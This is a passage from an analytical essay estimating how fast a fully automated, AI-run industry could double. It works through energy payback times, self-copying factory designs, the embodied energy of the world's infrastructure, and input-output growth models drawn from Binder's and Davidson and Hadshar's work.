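| Power chips | 151 days | Semiconductors | 235 days |
| Installing equipment on site | 242 days | Maintenance of non-residential buildings | 68 days |

Eight of the ten designed plants are within a factor of four of the existing industry. Trucking is the big exception because the emergency hours apply only to factories. The 732 days therefore reflect trucks that are parked for much of the week, while Binder's delivery fleet drives around the clock. Installation differs in the opposite direction because today's builders do by hand much of the work that the design assigns to robots, and robots count as capital.

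The industry figures are better evidence about equipment that exists, although each averages many different products. The AI-sized plants are harder to check because nobody has built them, and if the model left out a crane or a building, the calculated breakeven time would be too short. Binder treats these plants as design targets.

A long breakeven time adds little energy if the process itself uses little. If industry doubled every year, building trucks, which have a breakeven time of 732 days, would add 139% to the energy of moving goods. But Binder puts the energy of moving a kilogram 1,000 km at only about 0.3 MJ, so building the trucks would add 0.4 MJ. Aluminium's breakeven time of 38 days would add only 7% to the 85 MJ/kg used to produce it, but that is about 6 MJ/kg.

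### One estimate for all of industry

In a comment on *The Industrial Explosion*, the user lorentz-manifold divides average embodied energy for industry as a whole (about 100 MJ/kg) by specific power (1–10 W/kg) and concludes that industry could double in "several months to a year".

The division actually gives 116 to 1,157 days, or 0.3 to 3.2 years. Multiplying by 0.693 gives a doubling time of 80 days to 2.2 years, not counting the energy needed to build power plants. If the plants take a year to generate the energy used to build them, the range becomes 11 months to 2.9 years. Doubling within a year would then require an average power use of at least 7 W/kg, near the top of the commenter's range.

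The commenter argues that machines would run near the top of the power range because a well-planned automated industry wouldn't leave excavators idle. The 100 MJ/kg figure is also high for heavy machinery. At 60 MJ/kg, the breakeven time falls to 69–694 days, so a machine at the bottom of the power range would still need almost two years.

### Factories designed to copy themselves

The commenter also cites published designs for self-copying factories as a source of average figures. The most detailed is the NASA lunar factory from the first section, which came out of a 1980 summer study. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published the study as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. The factory's "seed", the equipment that lands first, weighs 100 tonnes and uses about 1.7 MW, all supplied by a canopy of solar cells. Robots dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant extracts the useful elements, and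 other machines cast, cut and assemble the parts.

| Part of the seed | Mass | Power | Specific power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15–76 t | 0.38–11 MW | 25–144 W/kg |
| Making parts | 0.1–20 t | 0.3–345 kW | 2–17 W/kg |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 t | 40 kW | 10 W/kg |
| Mining robots | 4.4 t | up to 10 kW | up to 2.3 W/kg |
| Paving robots | 12 t | up to 10 kW | up to 0.8 W/kg |
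| Central computer | 2.2 t | 37 kW | 17 W/kg |
| Solar canopy | 22 t | supplies the power | |

Overall, the seed uses about 17 W/kg, well above the commenter's range. But running at 1.7 MW for a year, it uses about 540 MJ for each kilogram of new factory, roughly nine times the embodied energy of ordinary machinery on Earth. Chemical processing takes 80–96% of the power.

The team assumed that the factory would copy itself in one year. They chose a mass of 100 tonnes partly because that was about four Apollo landings' worth of cargo, chose one year for similar reasons, and then estimated the power needed. The design is therefore not evidence that a factory could double in a year, or that it couldn't double faster. In their growth table, the team also allowed two calendar years for each working year, presumably because solar cells produce nothing during the two-week lunar night.

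One of the team's calculations does apply to other factories. If each seed builds a complete copy before the copy starts work, the total doubles every working year. If all the machines work together on the next unit and new parts start work immediately, the total grows 2.7-fold each year and doubles in about 0.69 years. The doubling-time formula assumes this second case.

#### What a factory can't make for itself

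NASA's lunar team wanted "closure", meaning that the factory could make every part and material it contained. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had reached 90–96% closure and planned to import the rest from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Freitas and Merkle report that the NASA team aimed for 100%, with a chip plant of about 7 tonnes. The published mass range for the seed excludes the chip plant, which is listed separately at 3 tonnes.

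To reach full closure, the team cut the number of chemical elements in the factory to 18. Making a kilogram of factory would still take 45 kg of lunar soil, compared with 2,984 kg if it used the 84 elements that US industry used in the 1970s. Reaching 90% closure would take only 2–14 kg, and nearly all the rest of the digging is for rare elements.

On Earth, industry mines solid rock, which takes energy to grind. At the 20 kWh per tonne that copper mines use, grinding 2,984 kg of rock takes about 215 MJ, several times the energy needed to make a kilogram of ordinary machinery. Grinding 14 kg takes about 1 MJ.

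*Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) calls nearly full closure "vastly easier" than full closure, because making chips requires heavy, high-tech equipment. But the few per cent still imported can take a lot of energy to make. In the humanoid estimate, electronics made up less than 5% of the mass but about a quarter of the embodied energy. A factory that imported all its electronics could import a similar share of its embodied energy, so its replication time would look shorter than a self-sufficient industry could manage.

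The *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* describes a smaller lunar design that weighs 37 tonnes in total. Its six-tonne chemical plant processes 40 times its own mass of soil a year. A workshop would use the output to copy itself, the chemical plant and a mass driver (an electromagnetic launcher) in 90 days. But the plant yields only 23 tonnes of aluminium, iron and silicon in that time, so making all 37 tonnes from those materials would take about 145 days, even with no waste.

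#### Solar colonies in the desert

Lackner and Wendt's auxon colony is the only one of these designs meant for Earth. According to Freitas and Merkle, its robots are 10–30 cm long and run on electrified ceramic tracks, with about one robot for every 10 square metres. Ovens at up to 2,300 °C separate the ten most common elements in desert soil. The colony doubles every three to six months.

Freitas and Merkle also list a mass of about 20 kg and a replication time of about 139 days for the auxons. The 20 kg can't be the mass of a whole seed, because the design includes kilns eight metres long. Lackner and Wendt didn't try to show that the colony could make everything it needs, and they didn't specify materials for the robots, furnaces, heat sensors or chip plant, so it is unclear which parts the colony would have to import.

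The energy floor allows a rough test of the doubling time of three to six months. At a sunny site, a square metre of today's panels delivers 1,136 MJ a year. For the colony to double in six months, everything on that square metre, including panels, tracks, ovens and robots, could take at most 820 MJ to make. For three months, the limit is 410 MJ. A solar farm built today takes 943 MJ per square metre, without any robots. The colony would need panels that take much less energy to make, and the less efficient panels of 1995 would have made the target harder to reach.

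#### Machines that make their own weight

Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, describes colonies on the Moon, Mercury and Mars and in the asteroid belt. The paper gives no seed mass, total power or estimated doubling time, but it does use "own mass production time", the time a machine takes to make its own weight in products. A 25-tonne machine that makes steel pipe needs two days, and machines that make nuts need 10 to 26 days. Shubov estimates 12–20 days for the whole chain of about five machines and the robots that assemble the parts.

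If industry doubled every year, and a chain of machines could make its own weight in products in 20 days, each kilogram of product would carry an extra energy cost equal to about 4% of the energy used to build a kilogram of the machines. This figure covers shaping and assembly but not mining, smelting or chips, and it depends on the parts being simple. Shubov lists metal 3D printers for unusual parts. At the listed weights and speeds, one small printer would take 32 days to print its own weight in steel, and another would take between 1.7 and 8.7 years.

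Shubov's colonies import turbines, complicated machinery and, on the Moon, solar cells from Earth, while making their own metals, glass covers for the cells, and simple parts. Astronauts run every site except the Moon, which operators on Earth control remotely. Shipments from Earth might rise during the first years of fast growth, and a colony would make almost all its own machinery only after 10–12 doublings.

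## How much energy is built into the world's existing machines, buildings and infrastructure?

Remaking everything people have built and still use would take roughly 3,200 exajoules (EJ) of delivered energy with today's methods, or about 19 years of industry's current energy use. Most of that energy would go into houses, roads and other structures that a self-copying industry could do without. Copying only the mines, factories, power plants and freight vehicles would take about 700 EJ, or four years of industry's energy use. The weight of the world's machinery is poorly known, so this second figure could be anywhere from two to nine years.

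### What the stock weighs

Researchers call the buildings, infrastructure, vehicles and equipment still in service the "in-use stock". Wiedenhofer, Streeck and colleagues (2024), in *From extraction to end‐uses and waste management*, estimated that it weighed 1,093 gigatonnes (Gt, billions of tonnes) in 2016.

| Use | Mass in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Roads | 313 Gt |
| Residential buildings | 290 Gt |
| Other civil engineering | 243 Gt |
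| Non-residential buildings | 234 Gt |
| All machinery, vehicles and short-lived products | 13 Gt |

Machinery and vehicles make up little more than 1% of the total mass. *Delineating the Technosphere* (Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2024) estimates a total of 1,020 Gt, including 17 Gt of movable objects, which include furniture and clothing. It puts cars, trucks and trains at about 3 Gt, ships at 0.6 Gt, aircraft at about 0.002 Gt, and factory equipment and construction equipment at about 2 Gt each. Power plants weigh 8.4 Gt, but that includes the concrete in hydroelectric dams.

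The two totals are close partly because they aren't independent. Wiedenhofer co-wrote both papers, and Galbraith and colleagues used his team's model as the framework for their estimate.

According to *Unveiling patterns in human dominated landscapes*, the stock has doubled roughly every 20 years, almost exactly in line with inflation-adjusted GDP. The World Economic Forum's *This is the total weight of everything humans have created since 1990* (2021) puts current growth at an average of 30 Gt a year over five years, while Galbraith and colleagues give 110 million tonnes a day, or 40 Gt a year.

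### How to weigh the world

Researchers can't weigh a country's material stock directly, so they estimate it in one of two ways. The top-down method uses decades of production and trade statistics to add up the material that went into long-lived products each year, then subtracts what has probably reached the end of its life.

Suppose 1.6 Gt of steel goes into new products this year, which is close to the real figure, and that this amount has grown by 3% a year. If every product lasts exactly L years, the stock is everything that entered use in the last L years:

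stock = 1.6 × (1 − e^(−0.03L)) / 0.03

Here e is again the mathematical constant. A life of 30 years gives 32 Gt of steel, and a life of 50 years gives 41 Gt. Real models spread retirements over many years instead of scrapping everything at the same age, but they still need an average life. The average life of buildings is hard to determine because many built in the last 50 years are still standing, and nobody knows when they will be demolished.

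The bottom-up method counts units, such as square metres of floor, and multiplies them by the material in each, such as kilograms of concrete per square metre. It doesn't require data on how long things last, but both the counts and the material per unit can be inaccurate. Estimates of the floor area of American buildings from satellite images and from official statistics differ by a factor of two to three. Olanrewaju and colleagues found 38% more concrete in the substructures of bridges than the plans showed.

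*Quantifying material stocks in long-lived products* (Streeck, Baumgart and colleagues, 2025) compares 32 studies. For a given use, such as roads or housing, the highest global estimate of material stocks was typically 2.1 times the lowest. The ratio was 1.6 for roads, 7 for non-residential buildings and 100 for the copper in non-residential buildings. Estimates of the economy-wide total for a single material agreed better, especially for cement. Machinery has been little studied at the global level. Two estimates for China's machinery differ by only 10%, but both could still be wrong.

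So estimates of the world's total steel mass are fairly reliable, but estimates of the steel in its factories are not. That uncertainty doesn't affect the energy total below, but it affects the figure for the smaller, self-copying base.

### From gigatonnes to exajoules

The next table uses a common breakdown by material of the 2020 stock, which weighed about 1,154 Gt. That breakdown gives only a combined 39 Gt for all metals and 23 Gt for wood, paper, glass and plastics, so the split within each group is approximate. The energies per kilogram for metals, plastics, glass and concrete are the typical delivered values from earlier sections, and the others are rounded engineering figures. One gigatonne at 1 MJ/kg is 1 EJ.

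| Material | Mass | Energy per kg | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 549 Gt | 1 MJ | 549 EJ |
| Gravel and sand | 386 Gt | 0.1 MJ | 39 EJ |
| Bricks | 92 Gt | 3 MJ | 276 EJ |
| Asphalt | 65 Gt | 3 MJ | 195 EJ |
| Steel and iron | 37 Gt | 22 MJ | 814 EJ |
| Aluminium | 1.1 Gt | 85 MJ | 94 EJ |
| Copper | 0.5 Gt | 30 MJ | 15 EJ |
| Plastics | 3 Gt | 80 MJ | 240 EJ |
| Glass | 4 Gt | 15 MJ | 60 EJ |
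| Wood and paper | 16 Gt | 10 MJ | 160 EJ |
| Total | 1,154 Gt | 2.1 MJ | 2,442 EJ |

Gravel makes up a third of the mass but less than 2% of the embodied energy, while steel makes up 3% of the mass and a third of the energy.

These figures cover only refined materials, so the energy used to turn them into finished goods and structures has to be added. For the 13 Gt of machinery, vehicles and similar goods, using 60 MJ/kg for finished machinery instead of about 26.5 MJ/kg for materials adds roughly 440 EJ. For buildings and roads, a 15% allowance for transport and site work adds about 315 EJ. The total is about 3,200 EJ.

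This is the energy needed to make the stock again, not the energy originally used to make it. Much of the steel in older buildings dates from a time when steelmaking took twice as much energy as it does now. The table also treats all the metal as made from ore, which is right for a copy because the original is still standing and can't be used as scrap.

#### A check against yearly energy use

Most published work on capital measures its annual inputs, so it provides only an indirect check on the 3,200 EJ figure. The world uses about 440 EJ of energy a year after conversion losses, of which industry uses nearly 40%, or about 170 EJ. The existing stock averages 2.8 MJ/kg. If additions have a similar average, net growth of 30–40 Gt a year takes 83–111 EJ, or half to two thirds of industry's energy. Replacing worn-out stock takes additional energy.

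That is plausible, since industry also makes fertiliser, packaging and other things that never join the stock. It also fits Södersten and colleagues' finding that making capital goods causes nearly 30% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. If it accounted for the same share of energy use, it would take about 130 EJ a year.

The check is more useful for setting an upper limit. If the stock embodied twice as much energy per kilogram, its net growth alone would take about as much energy as all of industry uses, or more. The total is therefore unlikely to be much above 5,000 EJ, unless what people build now takes much less energy per kilogram than what they built before.

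### Copying the whole world

Dividing 3,200 EJ by the 440 EJ that consumers and businesses use each year gives a copying time of 7.3 years. This assumes that all other energy use stops during the copying. With only industry's 170 EJ a year, the copy would take 19 years, and even that assumes that factories make nothing else and do no repairs.

Galbraith and colleagues put the world's primary energy use at about 20 terawatts, or 630 EJ a year. If electricity makes up a fifth of the delivered energy embodied in the world's machines, buildings and infrastructure, that stock embodies about 4,200 EJ of primary energy, or 6.6 years of supply at that rate.

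These figures are upper-end cases for an automated industry, because robots don't need apartments, schools or shopping centres. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder excludes capital that exists only to serve human labour before he calculates how fast the economy could grow. The calculation behind these figures also holds the energy flow at today's level, although any copy that included power plants would raise it.

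### Copying only what makes things

Galbraith and colleagues sort the stock by purpose, which makes it possible to pick out the parts that a self-copying industrial base would need. The table below assumes an embodied energy of 60 MJ/kg for equipment, 3 MJ/kg for structures (about right for concrete with a tenth of its weight in steel) and 10 MJ/kg for grids, which contain more metal. It counts all ships and a third of the mass of road and rail vehicles as freight.

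| Part of the base | Equipment | Structures | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and quarries | 0.4 Gt | 6.4 Gt | 43 EJ |
| Plants that process materials | 0.8 Gt | 13.2 Gt | 88 EJ |
| Factories | 2 Gt | 38 Gt | 234 EJ |
| Construction | 2 Gt | 6 Gt | 138 EJ |
| Power plants and fuel extraction | 0.7 Gt | 8.3 Gt | 67 EJ |
| Electricity grids | | 3 Gt | 30 EJ |
| Trucks, trains and ships | 1.6 Gt | | 96 EJ |
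| Total | 7.5 Gt | 75 Gt | 696 EJ |

This base makes up about 7% of the world's built mass and a little over a fifth of its embodied energy. At present rates, industry uses as much energy as is embodied in this base in 4.1 years, and total delivered energy reaches that amount in 1.6 years.

The list is incomplete. A tenth of the world's roads and a third of its warehouses would add about 90 EJ. A billion humanoid robots to replace the workers would add less than 12 EJ, which hardly affects the total.

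The energy supply matters more. Today's power plants and wells take little energy to build because the energy they supply comes from fuel. Solar farms with batteries that supplied industry's 170 EJ a year would embody about 240 EJ, at the payback time of 1.4 years estimated earlier. Replacing the power plants and fuel extraction in the table with these solar farms raises the total to about 870 EJ, or 5.1 years of industry's energy use.

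### The number that matters most

The masses in this smaller base are much less well supported than the world totals. Galbraith and colleagues had no direct data on factory buildings, so they subtracted homes, offices, schools and similar buildings from the total for all buildings. This left 127 Gt for industry and farming, which they divided among uses with what they call a "weakly informed" estimate. They give an uncertainty of a factor of three for the masses of factories and construction, and a factor of five for those of mines, materials plants and power plants.

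| Assumption changed | Years of industry's energy |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1 |
| All equipment weighs a third as much, or three times as much | 2.3–9.4 |
| Structures other than grids weigh a third as much, or three times as much | 3.2–6.6 |
| Equipment takes 39 or 101 MJ/kg to make | 3.2–5.9 |

The answer depends most on the mass of equipment, and there is reason to think an automated base would need less than 7.5 Gt. Industry uses 170 EJ a year, an average of 5.4 terawatts, which is only 0.7 W/kg if spread over 7.5 Gt of equipment. Even an excavator uses about 2.5 W/kg when it is working. So the equipment weighs less than Galbraith and colleagues estimate, stands idle most of the time, or probably both. Trucks and construction machines, for example, are parked for most of the week.

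An automated industry could run the same equipment day and night. At 2.5 W/kg, 5.4 terawatts would power only about 2.2 Gt of equipment. With the structures unchanged, copying them and the equipment would take 2.2 years of industry's energy, about two thirds of it for buildings and grids. Factories that ran all week would also need less floor space for the same output, which would shorten the time further.

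## How fast could a fully automated industry double with today's technology?

An automated industry that ran on solar panels and batteries and reinvested everything it made would need at least about 15 months to double with today's equipment. That minimum ranges from 11 months with generous inputs to a little over two years with cautious ones. A separate calculation from US economic accounts gives a doubling time of about 17 months for a solar-powered economy and about seven months for one that burns fossil fuels.

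### Putting the floor together

All three cases below assume a solar farm with enough batteries to run the machines through the night, so the payback time T is 1.4 years, with a range of 1.2 to 1.9. The embodied energies e are the middle and the two ends of the range for ordinary machinery. Specific power p is the hardest input to estimate. The central case uses 5 W/kg, between 2.5 for a working excavator and 10 for a machine tool.

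| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payback time T | 1.2 years | 1.4 years | 1.9 years |
| Embodied energy e | 39 MJ/kg | 60 MJ/kg | 101 MJ/kg |
| Specific power p | 10 W/kg | 5 W/kg | 2.5 W/kg |
| Breakeven time e/p | 45 days | 139 days | 468 days |
| T + e/p | 483 days | 650 days | 1,162 days |
| Minimum doubling time | 335 days | 451 days | 805 days |

Power plants account for 511 of the central case's 650 days, so their payback time matters most. The next table starts from the central case and varies one input at a time across its range.

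| Input changed | Range | Minimum doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Payback time T | 1.2–1.9 years | 400–577 days |
| Specific power p | 10–2.5 W/kg | 402–547 days |
| Embodied energy e | 39–101 MJ/kg | 417–516 days |

Specific power matters almost as much as the payback time, and it would matter more if the machines were idle much of the time. At 40 hours a week, the central case's machines would average only 1.2 W/kg, and the industry would take 759 days to double. Reinvesting only half of the output would double the central case's time to 901 days.

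The central case is probably a little too fast, because it leaves out wear and buildings. If 5% of the capital wears out each year, the doubling time rises from 451 to 495 days. The mines, factory halls and similar structures in the previous section's self-copying base embody about 190 EJ, a little over a year of industry's energy use, and copying them all would add about nine months to the doubling time. If running factories all week reduced the floor space they needed by the same proportion as the equipment, buildings would add less than three months. The masses behind these figures could be wrong by a factor of three to five.

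A gas plant takes only about 19 days to generate as much energy as it took to make its hardware. Using gas therefore lowers the minimum doubling time to about 110 days in the central case for machines, not counting wells and pipelines. At that speed, something other than energy would almost certainly limit growth, and identifying it would require a model of the whole economy.

### The fastest steady growth an economy can sustain

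The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest steady growth that a given set of production methods allows if people reinvest all output. Economists call it the Von Neumann growth rate. It depends on a simple balance, in which each industry's output has to cover four uses:

output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital + consumption

With consumption set to zero and every industry growing at the same rate r, this becomes

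x = Ax + Kx + rHx

Here x lists each industry's yearly output. A is the table of what industries buy from each other, and K is the table of capital they wear out, both from the section on counting methods. H lists the capital that each industry holds per dollar of yearly sales. An industry growing at rate r has to add r × H to its capital for every dollar it sells, which gives the last term. The Von Neumann rate is the value of r for which the equation balances with a positive output from every industry. Solving the equation also gives x, the mix of industries that grows fastest.

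The two-industry economy from the earlier section can show how this works. Suppose that both industries hold $1 of machinery per dollar of yearly sales, and that a tenth of it wears out each year. For every dollar of machinery sold:

1. The economy needs $0.50 of materials, so total sales are $1.50 and the two industries hold $1.50 of machinery.
2. The industries use up $0.40 of machinery as ordinary inputs.
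3. They replace $0.15 of worn-out machinery.
4. That leaves $0.45 of new machinery, which is 30% of the $1.50 they already hold.

The economy therefore grows at 0.30 a year and doubles in 2.3 years. If the machines ran twice as many hours, the same sales would need only $0.75 of machinery. If machines wear out with age regardless of use, replacement would fall to $0.075, the surplus would rise to $0.525, and growth would reach 0.70 a year. If they wear out in proportion to use, replacement would stay at $0.15 and growth would reach only 0.60.

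### Binder's estimate for the United States

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder solved the same equation for 398 US industries. He took A from the 2017 input-output tables of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), and H and K from its records of buildings and equipment. To the $27 trillion of private capital he added $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities, because private industry depends on them.

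He then added two industries that replace human workers. One makes $30,000 robot bodies that each do the physical work of four people. The other runs data centres, where each server does the mental work of 130 people and costs $425,000, including its share of the building, power and cooling. At wages of $70,000 a year, replacing a dollar of physical labour per year takes about $0.10 of robots, and replacing a dollar of any labour per year takes about $0.05 of computing equipment.

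The table gives annual growth rates for two levels of use. In "emergency" use, plants staff every shift as they would in wartime but still stop for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The other column assumes that every plant runs 168 hours a week, which no real plant could do.

| Step | Emergency use | All 168 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Add robots and computing | 0.79 | 1.26 |
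| Double the capital that mining needs | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Add lags of 1 month for equipment, 6 months for structures | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Let people consume part of the output | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Before subtracting consumption, the economy doubles in 1.2 years at emergency use and in about nine months at full use. Binder expects robots to fall between the two. These figures assume that equipment wears out with age, regardless of how much it is used. If it wore out in proportion to output instead, the free-labour growth rates would be about 0.025 and 0.09 lower.

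Most of this economy's output would be machinery, construction and metal. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Robots make up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Today's economy doesn't have that mix, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics* estimates that energy production couldn't double within the first two years after full automation.

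The third step may be too small an adjustment. Binder doubles the capital that mining needs to account for both poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels by a renewable grid. This lowers the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.70. But when he models the new grid directly, at 2023 costs, the rate falls to 0.61 with solar panels alone and 0.37 with four hours of battery storage, and he has since agreed that four hours isn't enough. The headline rate of 0.59 is therefore closer to a forecast for an economy that still burns a lot of fuel.

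### If factories changed their methods

Those rates assume that factories keep the methods of 2017, which suit expensive labour and low interest rates. Binder later asked how fast the economy could grow if it chose methods for speed, using only technology that exists or once existed. His central range is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. It comes mainly from four changes:

1. Companies stop paying for things that exist only because people work there, such as offices, payroll services and drivers' cabs.
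2. Average plants move closer to the best ones. A plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs, and Binder counts about a third of the spread between plants as a gap that good management could close.
3. Builders make cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. An economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold during a machine's 30-year life, so durability is worth very little.
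4. Factories use more labour and less machinery, because robots and computing cost only about 8% of a human wage.

If construction is also sped up, the first change brings growth to 0.88 a year at emergency use, and all four bring it to 1.28. Binder is most confident about the first change. The third relies on limits that an AI model estimated for each kind of equipment, not on measured ones.

Growth rises further, to as much as 1.84, if the economy can also choose among American production methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. The maximum growth rate implied by US tables has more than halved since 1947 because companies replaced workers with machines, which tied up more capital in each tonne of steel. Only 97 of the 398 industries make goods similar enough across the decades to compare, and the comparison is weaker for machinery than for electricity and aluminium.

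### What energy does in the model

Binder also used the model to measure how much of the limit comes from energy. This version of the model starts from emergency use and the first of the four changes, and ignores lags.

| Energy supply | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's mix, mostly fossil fuel | 1.15 | 7 months |
| All energy free | about 1.5 | 5.5 months |
| Solar panels, with fuel use converted to electricity | 0.48 | 17 months |

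Energy is a minor limit on how fast an industry running on fossil fuel could double. Even free energy would shorten the doubling time by less than two months, because the industry would still have to reproduce its machine tools, steel and other capital goods. If the industry ran on solar power, free energy would shorten the doubling time by nearly a year.

An industry's payback time helps explain the difference. This is how long the industry would need to make as much of its own product as is used to expand it. It includes what suppliers use, which makes it the economy-wide version of a power plant's energy payback time. Neither the industry nor an economy that depends on it can grow faster than one divided by the payback time.

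But this limit can be very loose. In the two-industry economy, selling an extra dollar of materials each year takes $1 of machinery. Making that machinery takes $1.11 of materials, counting all the suppliers and their wear, so the payback time for materials is 1.11 years. The same calculation for machinery gives 2.22 years. Separately, these payback times give growth limits of 0.90 and 0.45 a year, but the economy's true maximum is 0.30 because it has to supply both products. The two payback times add up to 3.33 years, and the true limit is exactly one divided by that total. This exact relationship holds only because machinery is the sole capital good.

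In the fossil-fuelled US economy, the limit that any single industry sets on growth is loose. Oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time, 0.11 years, which would allow growth of 9 a year. Electricity and machine tools are at about 0.08 years, and steel is at 0.05. No industry stands out, and the actual rate is 1.15 a year because hundreds of industries all need each other's products at once.

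If the economy runs on solar power, electricity generation has a payback time of 1.57 years, about 20 times that of machine tools. That alone limits growth to 0.64 a year, not far above the economy's actual rate of 0.48. When one industry's payback time is much longer than the others', that industry largely determines how fast the economy can grow, and the others slow it further.

The 1.57 years is also a check on the solar payback times calculated earlier, 0.83–1.15 years without storage. Binder's figure is higher, possibly because the tables include work by suppliers that a list of materials omits. The two methods share almost no data, so agreement within a factor of two is mildly reassuring. The doubling times are closer, at 15 months for the central floor and 17 for Binder's solar economy. That is partly luck, because the floor includes a night's worth of batteries but no buildings, while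 Binder's economy includes buildings and everything else industry needs.

Solar power is also too slow for the faster range of 1 to 2 a year. By the limit of 1/T, growth of 1 a year needs a payback time under 12 months, and growth of 2 needs one under six. Today's solar farms with batteries have payback times of at least 14 months. Without fossil fuel, an automated industry could not double in eight months even if it used the best methods for everything else, unless it found a better way to make electricity.

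### A year from capital values and wages

Davidson and Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, reached about a year by two shorter routes.

The first estimate compares the value factories produce with the value of their physical capital. In the BEA figures they use, US manufacturing produced $2.6tn of value in 2022 with $5.4tn of physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. They expect construction delays to lengthen this a little and round-the-clock operation to outweigh the cost of labour. Better management by AI might then cut the time by a factor of two to four, leaving "roughly 1 year or less".

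The $5.4 billion figure for manufacturing capital must be in the wrong units. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts private capital in the whole US economy at $27 trillion, which would make manufacturing's share only 0.02%. If the figure is $5.4 trillion, the share is a plausible 20%. The error doesn't affect the result, because the calculation uses only the ratio of capital to output. The note's summary table also inverts this ratio, though the text calculates it correctly.

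A more important correction shortens their starting estimate of two years. Factories would take two years to produce their own worth if the new factories stood idle until the end. If each new factory starts work at once, capital grows at 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and doubles in 1.4 years. Subtracting wear would lengthen the doubling time again.

The second method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot takes to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar raise this estimate to one or two years, because robot makers would have to build new factories rather than rent existing ones, and fast construction costs more. They then lower it to about a year by assuming that AI does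 the cognitive half of the work. They give this method less weight, and their appendix ends with doubling times "on the order of a few years".

Neither route adds much independent support to Binder's estimate. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting the capital-value approach, and Binder builds on Arnscheidt's earlier work. That approach is the Von Neumann calculation with a single industry, using data from the same agency. Its agreement with the 398-industry version mostly confirms that the industry detail doesn't change the order of magnitude.

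The wage method uses different data, but a wage reflects what labour is worth alongside the factories and power plants that already exist, so it can't show how long those take to copy. With Binder's inputs, a $30,000 robot does $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks, yet his model economy takes more than a year to double. Most of that time comes from the rough corrections for new factories. Without them, the estimate would be five months.

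### Objections to the input-output estimate

Binder's tables are in dollars, but physical growth can't depend on prices. Binder replies that the entries are detailed enough to follow the underlying tonnes and kilowatt-hours. He cites the economist Wassily Leontief, who invented input-output analysis and in 1945 used it to project US steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

A better reply is that the maximum growth rate doesn't depend on prices, as long as each industry sells one product at one price. Suppose materials doubled in price in the two-industry economy. Machinery makers would spend twice as many dollars on them, but each dollar of materials sales would need half as much machinery. These changes cancel, so the maximum growth rate would still be exactly 0.30. Real industries sell different products at different prices. Smelters, for example, pay less for electricity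 than other buyers, so an economy full of them would probably grow somewhat more slowly than the dollar figures imply.

The Von Neumann rate is a maximum that assumes all output is reinvested. Nobody would reinvest everything, so actual growth would be slower, but the maximum would not change. According to Binder, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. He also argues that competition would push reinvestment up. If two equal countries could both grow at up to 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much after two years. This argument is stronger for rival states and companies than for a single government that prefers to spend the output on its citizens.

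To test whether the US is unusual, Binder ran a coarser model of 45 industries for 18 OECD countries, with free labour and today's working hours. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data he distrusts, the growth rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, the same as the US figure in that model. The more detailed US tables give 0.61, so the coarse model seems to understate growth by about a tenth. He found no reliable figures for China, which makes more goods than any other country, but he expects somewhat faster growth there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital.

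The remaining objection is that the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker is unknown. In Binder's tables, making robots ten times as expensive and computing needs ten times as high cuts growth at emergency use from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, which lengthens the doubling time from 0.88 to 1.5 years. That is a somewhat larger effect than he suggests when he writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect growth significantly. He gives no growth rate for computing needs at the top of Carlsmith's range, 100 times the central value, but they would presumably slow the economy to a doubling every few years. He argues that the cost of running an AI system of any given ability falls quickly, so an expensive first generation wouldn't stay expensive for long.

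## How fast could it double if everything were redesigned for speed?

On paper, a solar power system made as light as possible and built to last only a year could repay the energy used to build it in about 10 days. Today's solar farms with batteries take about 17 months. The light system could double in roughly three to seven weeks, counting the factories that make it. The rest of industry would take about three and a half months to double unless engineers redesigned its machinery too. Nobody has built such a system, and the estimate comes mostly from Binder's 2026 series.

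### Why a short life costs so little

The glass and aluminium frame make up about 80% of a typical solar panel's weight today, and they mainly protect the cells from decades of weather. A fast-growing industry gains little from making panels last that long.

Suppose industry doubles every D years and a panel produces steadily for L years. Valuing each year's output as of the day the panel starts work, the panel is worth this share of one that lasts forever:

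share = 1 − 2^(−L/D)

| Industry doubles every | Value of a one-year panel compared with a 25-year panel |
|---|---|
| 35 years | 5% |
| 1 year | 50% |
| 3 months | 94% |
| 1 month | over 99.9% |

In today's economy, a one-year panel saves energy only if making it takes less than a twentieth of the energy needed to make a 25-year panel. If industry doubled every year, less than half would be enough. Making Binder's panel takes less than 1%, not counting the mounting.

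### A panel like plastic sheeting

The panel is a thin plastic film that robots would unroll on the ground and pin down with steel staples, much as farmers lay plastic sheeting over soil. It contains two layers of perovskite, a type of light-absorbing crystal. Each layer is half a micrometre thick, compared with 130 micrometres for a silicon wafer, but absorbs about 99% of the light it can use. The upper layer captures visible light, and the lower one captures the near-infrared light that passes through it.

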